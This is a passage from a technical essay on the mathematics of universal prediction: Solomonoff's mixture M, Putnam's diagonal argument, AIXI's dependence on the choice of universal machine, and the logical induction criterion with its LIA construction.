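For a random source, M's forecasts should approach the true probabilities. In each round, M's expected extra log loss, in nats, is at least twice the squared difference between the two forecasts (Pinsker's inequality). Adding up all the rounds gives

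$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

where x_{<t} is the data before round t. For the 100-bit source, the right-hand side is about 34.7. A forecast that is off by at least 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most about 3,466. Solomonoff proved a bound of this kind in 1978. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, derives a version that uses a different distance between forecasts.

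Unlike the bound on log loss, the bound on squared error assumes that the data really come from μ.

### Many predictors meet the criterion

The criterion behind these bounds does not mention programs' lengths or coin tosses. It requires a predictor P to dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, so that for each ν there is a constant c_ν > 0 with

$$P(x) \ge c_\nu\,\nu(x) \quad\text{for every } x.$$

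This is the bounded form of a comparison-class criterion, with an allowance of log₂(1/c_ν) bits for each rival. M meets it, but so does a mixture with any other positive weights, so the criterion barely constrains early predictions. For example, one mixture gives a weight of 0.999 to a predictor that is certain the first million symbols will all be 1, and gives M the remaining 0.001. This mixture still dominates everything that M dominates, and its total log loss is at most 10 bits more than M's, but it gives the first symbol a probability of at least 99.9% of being 1.

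Changing the universal machine also changes the weights. If programs for the old machine need a 1,000-bit translator to run on the new one, the 100-bit source may need a 1,100-bit program. The bound is still finite, but it's useless for the first 1,100 symbols. According to Sterkenburg, the predictors obtained by feeding coin tosses to universal machines are exactly the mixtures whose weights are lower semicomputable. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a proof by Wood and colleagues that some predictors dominate the whole class without being equivalent to any such mixture.

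The bounds for M need only positive weights, so they don't depend on giving shorter programs more weight. This weakens the common argument that M justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, because it favors shorter programs. A program that is long on one machine can also be short on another. *Sterkenburg argues universal method of prediction is impossible*, a summary of Sterkenburg's doctoral thesis by the Dutch research institute CWI, reports that he also rejects this justification.

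### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument that limits any such project. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's search for a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam required a method to be computable and to eventually detect any computable pattern, and he proved that no formula of Carnap's kind can meet both requirements.

For any computable predictor P, there is a computable binary sequence on which P never gives the symbol that comes next a probability above 1/2. Each symbol in the sequence is 0 if P, having seen the earlier symbols, gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. A program can carry out this rule because P is computable.

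Laplace's rule of succession, for example, gives the symbol 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k ones in n symbols. This probability starts at 1/2, so the sequence starts with 1. The probability then rises to 2/3, so the next symbol is 0, which brings it back to 1/2. This produces the alternating sequence 101010... After 1,000 symbols, Laplace's rule has lost about 1,005 bits, while a predictor that always alternates has lost none.

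The same construction shows that no computable predictor P dominates every computable measure. P gives the first t symbols of its own bad sequence a probability of at most 2^(−t), while a single computable measure gives them a probability of 1 for every t. If P dominated that measure, it would give them at least some fixed positive probability c for every t, but 2^(−t) is smaller than c when t is large enough.

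Carnap replied that no physicist would take some computable patterns seriously, such as a law that all prime-numbered positions are red. He wanted to consider only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. This restriction is a reasonable way to make the criterion easier to meet. A program can list all the deterministic laws of this kind, so a computable mixture can cover them. But covering only these laws does not meet Putnam's requirement, which was to cover every computable pattern.

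Putnam believed scientists could do better than Carnap's formulas by accepting the first proposed hypothesis that the data had not refuted. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, objects that this method depends on where the hypotheses come from. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so a complete supply would have to come from an incomputable source. A Bayesian mixture with access to the same source would also learn every computable pattern.

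### Why M escapes, and what it costs

No program can list all the computable measures and nothing else, because a program that is supposed to compute probabilities may never return an answer, and no general method can identify such programs in advance. If such a list could be produced, a program could mix the measures on it into a computable predictor that dominated them all, which Putnam's argument rules out.

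The class of lower semicomputable semimeasures avoids this problem by including the faulty programs. If a machine stops printing, the probability it would have given to further symbols is lost, and what remains is still a semimeasure. A program can therefore list all the machines, run them in turns and add up their probabilities. The running total approaches M(x) from below, so M belongs to the class that it dominates.

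The diagonal construction does not work on M because it would have to determine whether M(1 | x) is above 1/2. Suppose that after a day of computing, the programs that print x followed by 0 have a total weight of 0.001, and those that print x followed by 1 have a total weight of 0.0001. The prediction so far is 91% for 0. A week later, a 5-bit program that printed x long ago prints a 1. This adds 1/32 to the second total and changes the prediction to 97% for 1. Nobody can tell whether another program still running will do the same.

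Leike and Hutter classify M(x) as lower semicomputable, but the prediction M(1 | x) as only *limit computable*. This means that a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, but no program can compute how long to wait for a given accuracy, because that would make M computable. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the least that an ideal needs, since an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything beyond it. Some natural-looking changes to M produce a semimeasure that is not even limit computable. For certain universal machines, removing the programs that stop printing has this effect.

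A computable algorithm therefore cannot meet the criterion, however much time and memory it has. Stopping the approximation of M early doesn't help. An algorithm that computes for 2^n steps before predicting symbol n is still a computable predictor, so on some computable sequence its log loss is at least one bit per symbol forever. A computable algorithm can meet a dominance criterion only if the comparison class is smaller.

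Sterkenburg argues that M is not a universal method even if incomputable methods count. If the semimeasures in the class are treated as rival learning machines instead of hypotheses about the data, M does as well as any of them, up to a constant. But a learning machine must predict the next symbol, and M's predictions are only limit computable. If limit computability is acceptable for M, the rivals should include every limit-computable predictor, and the diagonal argument applies again, because each of these predictors fails on some limit-computable sequence. Allowing still less computable methods leads to the same problem at every level. The error bound remains true, but it compares M with only some of the predictors that are no harder to compute than M.

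### AIXI

M is designed for a predictor that cannot affect the data. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, gives the movement of the planets as an example, or the stock market for someone too poor to influence it. Marcus Hutter extended the theory to a learner that acts. In each round, his agent AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Write V_ν^π for the discounted reward that a policy π can expect in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI follows a policy that maximises

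$$V_\xi^\pi = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi, \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where ν ranges over all lower semicomputable environments and ξ is their mixture. After each round, Bayes' rule updates the weights.

AIXI is even harder to compute than M. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is not limit computable, because choosing the best action may require settling an exact tie. A policy that only has to come within some small ε of the best value is limit computable.

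AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own actions, much as M learns to predict a sequence, but it may not learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. In 2008 Legg described Hutter's results as the strongest known for a completely general agent. One of those results was that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent.

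Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that every policy, even one that never does anything, is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. Suppose a rival did at least as well as a policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that replays the observations and rewards of that history, whatever the agent does, and then checks the next action. If the action is the one π chooses, every later reward is 1; otherwise, every later reward is 0. The rival does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program has to store only one finite history and one action.

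Pareto optimality is a weak property in prediction as well. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that Bayesian mixtures are Pareto optimal, but a forecaster who always predicts 0.5 is too, because under log loss every other forecaster does worse when the source is a fair coin. Dominance gives predictors a stronger guarantee, but AIXI has no such guarantee for its rewards.

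### Bad universal machines

A poor choice of universal machine costs a predictor a fixed number of bits, but it can ruin an agent permanently. Leike and Hutter show this with what they call a *dogmatic prior*. Take any computable policy π, such as always doing nothing. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from it. For a small ε, form the new mixture

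$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is also a universal mixture, because every environment still has positive weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probabilities to everything it sees, so no observation can change their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, the agent remains 99% confident that departing from π would bring zero reward forever, so it values any departure at less than 0.01. As long as it expects more than 0.01 from following π, it never departs, even if another action would earn a reward of 1 in every round.

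ξ' predicts nearly as well as ξ. It gives every history at least 1/200 of the probability that ξ gives it, so its log loss is at most about 7.6 bits higher. The agent predicts what it actually sees well. Its mistaken belief is about actions it never takes, so log loss does not measure the mistake.

The effect appears even in sequence prediction if the agent earns a reward of 1 for each correct bit and maximizes future rewards as well as the next one. If a policy π gets only a third of the bits right, AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π does the same, which is worse than tossing a coin. If the agent maximizes only the next reward, the threat of later punishment doesn't change its choices, and AIXI succeeds at prediction.

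Agents with a finite lifetime of m rounds can fare worse. Leike and Hutter construct a machine whose programs begin with m extra bits that determine whether to reverse each of the agent's actions. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every action has the same expected reward for the agent, and every policy maximises that expected reward.

These results also affect a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed, which scores a policy by V_ξ^π. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same universal machine. If they use different ones, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible if the measure uses a suitable universal machine.

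### Asymptotic optimality

The weaker criterion of asymptotic optimality comes in two versions. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, study both. Let V*_t be the best value available after the history up to round t, and V^π_t the value of continuing with π. A policy is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class,

$$V^*_t - V^\pi_t \to 0,$$

and *weakly* asymptotically optimal if only the average gap vanishes:

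$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n \bigl(V^*_t - V^\pi_t\bigr) \to 0.$$

A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes, provided that they become rare. An agent caught in a trap meets both versions.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the discounting is computable, no policy is strongly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. Suppose that going up always earns 1/2, going down earns 0, and each round counts for 1% less than the one before. Going down 28 times in a row lowers the agent's value, measured at the start of the run, by about 0.12, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making such runs. A second environment is identical until then, but afterwards 28 consecutive moves down unlock a reward of 1 for every further move down, so always going down is worth about 0.75. The agent still keeps going up for 1/2, because nothing it has seen distinguishes the two environments.

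No computable policy is even weakly optimal. The proof uses Putnam's construction with actions in place of symbols. For any computable policy π, there is a computable environment that gives reward 1 for every action except the one π chooses, so π always receives reward 0.

Incomputable policies can be weakly optimal if the agent discounts the future at a constant rate. Lattimore and Hutter's agent usually acts as if it were in the first environment on a list that fits everything it has seen. In round t, it has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t rounds. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, but the share of time the agent spends on them shrinks toward zero. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal, but Laurent Orseau proved that it is not, because it stops exploring in some environments.

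Whether any policy is weakly optimal depends on the rate of discounting. If round k has a weight of 1/(k(k+1)), half the remaining weight at age t lies beyond age 2t. The agent therefore becomes more far-sighted as it ages, and adequately testing an unfamiliar course of action may take as long as its whole life so far. It loses too much reward if it repeats such tests forever and fails to discover some environments if it avoids them, so no policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under this discounting.

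The proof against strong optimality applies to policies that fix one action for each history. An agent that randomises can keep exploring even as its chance of exploring in a given round falls to zero. If it explores with probability 1/ln t in round t, for example, it will still make infinitely many exploratory runs of 28 rounds. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that is strongly optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded, but Inq is not computable either.

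Lattimore and Hutter do not think their results rule out general artificial intelligence. The environment that defeats a computable policy is about as complex as the policy and is adversarial to it, and most environments are not adversarial. They also note that a program with a source of random numbers can run their agent on a smaller class of environments that a program can list. One such class contains the environments with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and rewards that are rational numbers.

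### Replies on the choice of machine

*Realism about the external world* defends the universal semimeasure by relying only on conclusions that hold for every universal machine. As *Realism about the external world* (2026) points out, for any two universal machines U and V there are positive constants c and C with

$$c\,M_U(x) \le M_V(x) \le C\,M_U(x) \quad\text{for every } x.$$

Theorems about M that ignore constant factors therefore hold whichever machine one chooses. This is a good reply for long-run prediction, but it does not help AIXI, because ξ and the dogmatic mixture also differ by at most constant factors and still recommend opposite actions.

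*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that the universal prior is not arbitrary, because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. It also states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this prior, though AIXI does not get the most reward in every environment. AIXI is optimal in this sense by definition, and so is an agent with a dogmatic prior when judged by its own prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concedes that a bad universal prior can prevent AIXI from ever acting optimally.

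A convincing account of which machines are *natural* would answer Leike and Hutter. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the ranking he was looking for does not exist. Hutter had suggested accepting only machines with a short translator to and from some reference machine, but the dogmatic machine can pass this test. When ε is 0.01, programs for the reference machine need only about 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction has to describe π, but that description is short if π is the policy of doing nothing. Someone also still has to choose the reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* averages over universal machines and proves that this produces the same class of predictors as before. It concludes that a natural subclass of machines, if there is one, cannot allow arbitrary weights on machines.

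The remaining option is to change the agent, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does by adding deliberate exploration to AIXI. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal whichever universal machine it uses, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a limit-computable version. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward.

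## The logical induction criterion: prices no efficient trader can exploit

Solomonoff's theory is about predicting future data, and it gives the predictor unlimited time to calculate. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about the result of a calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with a computer that runs a known program. A person may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, and no amount of thinking will tell her how the coin landed. She may also be unsure because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and she has not had time to calculate that herself.

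Nobody can compute the 10^1,000,000th digit of π, so a sensible person would give each of its ten possible values a probability of about 10%. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. The true value follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of that value as of the sum. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that avoiding every Dutch book therefore requires knowing every logical truth.

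One response, which goes back to Ian Hacking in 1967, requires a reasoner to respect an implication only after someone has proved it. This leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof, when the reasoner most needs them. The logical induction criterion fills this gap with a condition on how a reasoner's probabilities change over an infinite series of days.

### Markets, deduction and plausible worlds

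A *deductive process* is a growing sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, that a program can produce. D_n contains what someone has established by day n. In the standard example, it contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence a price, which is a rational number between 0 and 1. If P_n(φ) = 0.75, anyone can buy or sell shares in the sentence φ for 75 cents each on day n. Like a ticket in a Dutch book, a share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so the price also represents a reasoner's 75% probability for φ.

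Garrabrant and colleagues compare a market to a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence, in which the reasoner fills in one column of beliefs a day. Writing the beliefs down separates what she already believes from what she could work out. Most people know that 1+1 is even, for example, but they have to count to tell whether a sum of fourteen ones is even.

A share is hard to value while the truth of its sentence is unsettled, so the criterion considers many *worlds*, each of which labels every sentence true or false. A world is *plausible* on day n if it labels everything in D_n true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", but it need not follow the rules of arithmetic. Until D_n includes a sentence about a far digit of π, the digit is 7 in some plausible worlds and 3 in others. In some it is both, because only arithmetic rules that out. Including these impossible worlds allows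 for logical uncertainty and keeps the definition computable. A program can check with a truth table whether a finite list of labels is plausible, but no program can check in general whether the list is consistent with arithmetic.

### Traders and exploitation

A *trader* is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n is a formula that turns the prices through that day into numbers of shares to buy or sell. It can use prices, rational constants, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and the reciprocal 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. These formulas are continuous, so a small enough change in prices changes the order only slightly. A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out its formula for day n in time bounded by a polynomial in n.

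One of the paper's examples is a trading strategy that compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", which must have the same truth value. If φ costs 30 cents and "not not φ" costs 50 cents, the strategy buys 0.2 shares of φ for 6 cents and sells 0.2 shares of "not not φ" for 10 cents. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, leaving a profit of 4 cents.

Write T_i[φ] for the number of shares of φ that the trader buys on day i, with a negative number for a sale, and let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in world W and 0 if it is false. The value of the trader's holdings in W after n days, including cash, is

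$$V_n(W)=\sum_{i\le n}\sum_{\varphi} T_i[\varphi]\,\bigl(W(\varphi)-P_i(\varphi)\bigr).$$

The trader *exploits* the market if the values V_n(W), taken over every day n and every world W that is plausible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. This means that its possible loss never exceeds some fixed amount, while its possible gain has no limit over time.

A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is a *logical inductor*.

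### Three ways to exploit a market

Suppose a market prices φ and its negation at $0.40 each, every day, and a trader buys one share of each daily. The pair costs $0.80, and in every plausible world one of the two shares is worth $1, so the trader's net value rises by $0.20 a day. It never falls below zero and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market.

This trader's program contains no information about what φ means, and it profits even if D never settles whether φ is true. A trader can specialise in one logical rule and ignore everything else, whereas the experts in a regret bound must predict in every round. Another trader could wait until D contains "φ or ψ", then buy ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30. The shares cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10, even if neither sentence can be proved in arithmetic.

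Buying one share of φ and one of its negation every day would lose money if their prices later rose to 0.60 each. A more careful trader buys

$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-P_n(\varphi)-P_n(\neg\varphi)\bigr)$$

shares of each, so its daily profit is the square of this number. It makes 4 cents a day when both prices are 0.40, and it stops buying when they add up to 1 or more. If its total profit had no upper limit, it would exploit the market. In a logical inductor, the two prices can therefore add up to 0.80 or less on only finitely many days.

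Some traders have no guaranteed profit until D contains the sentence they bet on. Suppose a market always prices "1+1=2" at $0.50, D first contains this sentence on day 100, and a trader buys one share a day. On day 99, the trader's lowest plausible value is −$49.50, because the sentence is still false in some plausible worlds. On day 100, those worlds stop being plausible, and the trader's value is $50 in all the others. It gains another 50 cents every day after that, so this trader exploits the market too.

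The upper bound also counts gains that a trader never collects. Suppose D never proves or refutes a sentence, and the sentence's price falls towards zero. A trader can buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, and so on, halving the limit each time. It never spends more than $1 in total, but it eventually holds a million shares, which are worth $1 million in any plausible world where the sentence is true. The trader therefore counts as exploiting the market.

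### Why rising stakes do not count

The lower bound in the definition excludes traders that make money only by risking more and more. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys 10 shares of a sentence at a low price and sells them at a high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and so on. Suppose it buys at 0.40 and sells at 0.60, and D never settles the sentence. In the worst plausible world, the sentence is false, so the shares are worthless.

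| Shares in the batch | Cost | Lowest plausible value before the sale | Value after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4 | −$4 | $2 |
| 100 | $40 | −$38 | $22 |
| 1,000 | $400 | −$378 | $222 |
| 10,000 | $4,000 | −$3,778 | $2,222 |

Every batch makes a profit, but no fixed sum covers all the possible losses, so the trader does not exploit the market. A trader that makes the same trades with only one share gains 20 cents each time and is never more than 40 cents down. It exploits the market if the price keeps swinging between 0.40 and 0.60.

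Without a lower bound, no market could meet the criterion. Suppose D never settles a sentence, and one trader buys a share of it every day while another sells one. After n days, the buyer's profit in a world where the sentence is true is the sum of 1 − P_i over those days. The seller's profit in a world where it is false is the sum of the P_i. The two profits add up to n, so at least one grows without limit, whatever prices the market sets.

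### MarketMaker: prices that defeat one trader

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable market that meets the criterion. They prove this by constructing an algorithm, LIA, from three subroutines called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker protects the market against a single trader. It receives the trader's strategy for day n as a formula, so it can calculate what the trader would order at any prices. It then looks for prices at which the order is nearly worthless. To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting them. The rule adds the number of shares the trader would buy to the price of each sentence, or subtracts the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

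$$\text{new price of }\varphi=\max\bigl(0,\min(1,\;P(\varphi)+T_n[\varphi])\bigr).$$

Only the prices that the rule leaves unchanged matter, so it is not a problem that the rule adds shares to dollars. The strategy mentions only finitely many sentences, say k of them, so a list of their prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. With one sentence, this means that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal.

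At a fixed point, the trader does one of three things with each sentence: it makes no trade, buys shares at $1, or sells shares at $0. A share is always worth between $0 and $1, so the trader cannot profit in any world.

The prices at a fixed point may be irrational, but a market's prices must be rational. For example, a trader that buys 1 − 2p² shares at price p stops buying at p = 1/√2 (about 0.7071). On day n, MarketMaker therefore accepts any prices at which the day's trade gains at most 2^(−n) in every world. At 0.70, this trader buys 0.02 shares and could gain 0.6 cents, which is acceptable up to day 7. From day 8 the price must be closer to the fixed point, and 0.707 is close enough up to day 13. Because the strategy is continuous, some rational prices near the fixed point always pass the test. MarketMaker finds them by trying the possible price lists one at a time, checking each against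 at most 2^k combinations of true and false.

The daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to less than 1 over any number of days, so the trader's total gain stays below $1 and the trader cannot exploit the market.

There may be many suitable prices. Suppose a trader buys 1 − p − q shares of both φ and its negation, where p and q are their prices. It makes no trades when p + q = 1, so prices of 0.3 and 0.7 work as well as 0.5 and 0.5. The order of the search determines which pair MarketMaker returns.

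### Why strategies must be continuous

Brouwer's theorem can fail for discontinuous maps, and no market could satisfy the criterion if traders could use discontinuous strategies. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 0.5", which arithmetic can express because the market is computable. A trader with a discontinuous strategy could buy a share of χ whenever the price is below 0.5 and sell one otherwise. If the price is 0.49, χ is true and the trader gains 51 cents by buying. If the price is 0.50, χ is false and the trader gains 50 cents by selling. The trader profits at every price, so it could exploit any market by betting on a new sentence of this kind each time D settled the previous one.

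A continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others must trade nothing at some price in between. Suppose the trader buys one share at 0.49 or below, sells one at 0.51 or above, and changes its order linearly between those prices. At 0.50 it trades nothing, so MarketMaker can choose that price. Since χ is then false, a second trader might try to profit by always selling 0.3 shares. If MarketMaker faces both traders, it can lower the price to 0.497, where the first trader buys the 0.3 shares that the second one sells. At that price χ is true, and the second trader loses about 15 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely a trader can read the prices.

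A series of such sentences, one for each day, is in effect Putnam's diagonal sequence for the market. A market can still meet the logical induction criterion, because the criterion compares it only with traders that run in polynomial time and whose orders vary continuously with the prices.

### Budgeter: limiting the losses

The criterion requires prices that no efficient trader can exploit, but MarketMaker handles only one trader at a time. Adding all the traders' orders together would not work. If one trader gains 20 cents a day and another loses 20 cents a day, their combined profit is always zero, so MarketMaker could keep the combination from making money while the first trader still exploits the market.

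Budgeter prevents this by changing any trader into one that never loses more than a chosen amount b. If the original trader's value has already fallen to −b or below in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all its further trades. Otherwise, it multiplies the day's order by

$$\min_{W}\;\frac{1}{\max\left(1,\;\dfrac{\text{loss from today's order in }W}{b+V_{n-1}(W)}\right)},$$

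where W ranges over the worlds that are plausible on day n. The quantity b + V_{n−1}(W) is the money the trader has left in W. With a budget of $5 and an earlier loss of $3 in some world, for example, the trader has $2 left there. If today's order could lose $8 in that world, Budgeter cuts the order to at most a quarter of its size. The original trader's value could now be −$11, so if that world remains plausible at the end of the day, Budgeter allows no more trades.

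Budgeter does not change the trades of a trader whose losses always stay below b. An exploiting trader's possible losses are bounded by definition, so Budgeter leaves all its trades unchanged for some large enough whole number b.

Budgeter is also the only subroutine that uses the deductive process D directly. MarketMaker guards against gains in every world, including worlds that D has ruled out, so it doesn't require information about which sentences are true. D affects LIA's prices by determining how much money each trader has left. A trader that keeps buying false sentences runs out of money, much as a hypothesis that promises too much does in the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues.

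### TradingFirm: combining all the traders

TradingFirm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders. No general method can determine whether a given program always runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm pairs every program with every polynomial f as a time limit. On day n, it stops the program after f(n) steps. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, the trader does nothing that day. Every item on the list is therefore an efficiently computable trader, and every such trader appears at least once. Solomonoff's theory could not use time limits this way, because no computable list of time limits covers all computable predictors.

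Trader number k starts trading on day k. TradingFirm takes one copy of it for each budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and adds up all the copies of all the traders:

$$\text{TradingFirm}_n=\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-(k+b)}\;\text{Budgeter}_n(b,\text{trader }k).$$

The copy of the third trader with a budget of $10, for example, has a weight of 1/8,192. The weights fall much faster than the budgets rise, so the most that all the copies together can lose is

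$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-(k+b)}\,b=2.$$

The sum has infinitely many terms, but a program can still compute it. Only the first n traders are active on day n, and TradingFirm can calculate a limit on how much each could have lost by then. Budgeter doesn't change copies whose budgets exceed that limit, so TradingFirm can combine them into a single term.

### LIA and the proof

On each day, LIA gives its past prices to TradingFirm, which returns one combined strategy. LIA passes this strategy to MarketMaker, and the prices that MarketMaker finds are LIA's prices for the day:

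$$\text{LIA}_n=\text{MarketMaker}_n\bigl(\text{TradingFirm}_n(\text{LIA}_{<n}),\;\text{LIA}_{<n}\bigr).$$

To prove that LIA meets the criterion, suppose some efficiently computable trader exploits it. That trader is number k on TradingFirm's list. Leaving out its trades before day k changes its value by a limited amount, so the remaining trades still exploit LIA. For some budget b, Budgeter leaves these trades unchanged.

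In any plausible world, TradingFirm's value is 2^(−(k+b)) times the value of this copy, plus whatever the other copies are worth. The other copies can lose at most $2 together, and MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's value below $1. The value of this copy must therefore satisfy

$$2^{-(k+b)}\,V_n(W)-2<1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V_n(W)<3\cdot2^{\,k+b}.$$

This upper limit is the same for every day and every plausible world. But a trader that exploits the market has no such limit, so the assumption was false, and no efficiently computable trader exploits LIA.

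The proof works for any order of the traders and any order in which MarketMaker searches through the prices. LIA is therefore a family of algorithms that can give the same sentence different probabilities on the same day. It is also hard to say why LIA gives a sentence the probability it does. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, acknowledge that the way LIA updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

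### From the criterion to convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties of good reasoning from the criterion, without referring to LIA. They prove each property by describing a trader that would exploit any market that lacked it. One of these properties is *convergence*, which means that the price of each sentence approaches a limit over time.

If the price of φ has no limit, there are two levels such that it falls below the lower one and rises above the higher one infinitely often. Suppose these are 0.40 and 0.60. A trader could buy below 0.40 and sell above 0.60, but its strategy must be continuous and its stakes must not keep growing. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore have the trader change its orders gradually and always hold between zero and one share.

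Let H be the number of shares it held at the end of the previous day. The trader's order for day n is

$$T_n[\varphi]=(1-H)\,\text{Low}(P_n(\varphi))-H\,\text{High}(P_n(\varphi)).$$

The function Low is 1 for prices up to 0.40, falls linearly to 0 at 0.45, and stays at 0 for higher prices. High is 0 for prices up to 0.55 and 1 for prices of 0.60 and above. The trader therefore buys only below 0.45 and sells only above 0.55.

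If the trader starts with no shares and the price is 0.42, it buys 0.6 shares. When the price falls to 0.38, it buys another 0.4, so it has spent 40.4 cents on one share. It sells 0.4 of the share at 0.57 and the rest at 0.62, receiving 60 cents in total and making a profit of 19.6 cents. It can then start again.

To show that the trader exploits the market, compare each trade with a price of 0.50. Every share it buys costs at least 5 cents less than that, and every share it sells brings in at least 5 cents more. It never holds more than one share, so its cash after n days is at least

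$$-0.50+0.05\times(\text{total number of shares bought and sold}).$$

The trader's shares cannot have a negative value, so its holdings are worth at least this much in every world, and it can never lose more than 50 cents. Each full swing in the price makes the trader buy and sell one share, which raises the bound by 10 cents. Because there are infinitely many swings, the bound grows without limit. A program can quickly write out the formula for day n, because the formula consists of n copies of the same short rule. The trader is therefore efficiently computable and exploits the market, so no logical inductor can have prices that swing forever.

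The same argument works for any two levels, however close together. It shows that the price has a limit, but not how soon the price gets close to it.

### Variations on the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues regard polynomial time as a convenient choice. The construction needs a list of traders and a deductive process, and the same proof works if the list contains only linear-time traders. The resulting market would take less computing, but the criterion would guarantee less. If a pattern takes n² steps to detect, linear-time traders may be unable to profit from it, and the market's prices may never reflect it.

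The form of the strategies can also change. A formula could be limited to straight-line pieces, or it could give a range of acceptable orders instead of a single one. With a range, a trader could buy one share of χ when the price is below 0.5, sell one when it is above 0.5, and accept any order between those two when it is exactly 0.5. This fills the gap in the discontinuous strategy, so there is again a price at which the trader accepts making no trade. Another option is to hide the prices from traders, who would instead see sentences randomly marked true or false, with each sentence's price as its probability of being marked true. The criterion would then require that, with probability 1, no trader exploits the market.

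*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) applies a similar definition of exploitation to a market where games settle the bets. An agent's holdings of a sentence that is always true are in effect its money, and the agent exploits the market if these holdings have a lower bound but no upper bound. The proof that no agent does so resembles the proof for LIA. If one agent's holdings grew without limit, the total would too, because no other agent's holdings can fall below zero. But this cannot happen, because the agents together always hold equal numbers of shares in a sentence and its negation, and so win as many games as they lose.

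The sentences can be about things other than mathematics. LIA treats basic sentences as numbered items and receives only reports such as "number 92,305 or number 19,666 is true". The items could be bits in the images from a webcam, with the deductive process reporting each image as it arrives. If a light came on in every tenth image and the market kept pricing this at 0.50 for those images, a trader would gain 50 cents on each share it bought.

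A single market could also cover both webcam bits and arithmetic. If the camera pointed at a screen showing digits of π, traders could profit from any mismatch between the price of a digit and the price of its image. The formal definition requires a computable deductive process, which a camera filming the outside world may not provide. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the details to later work.

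## What is gained by stating the criterion first

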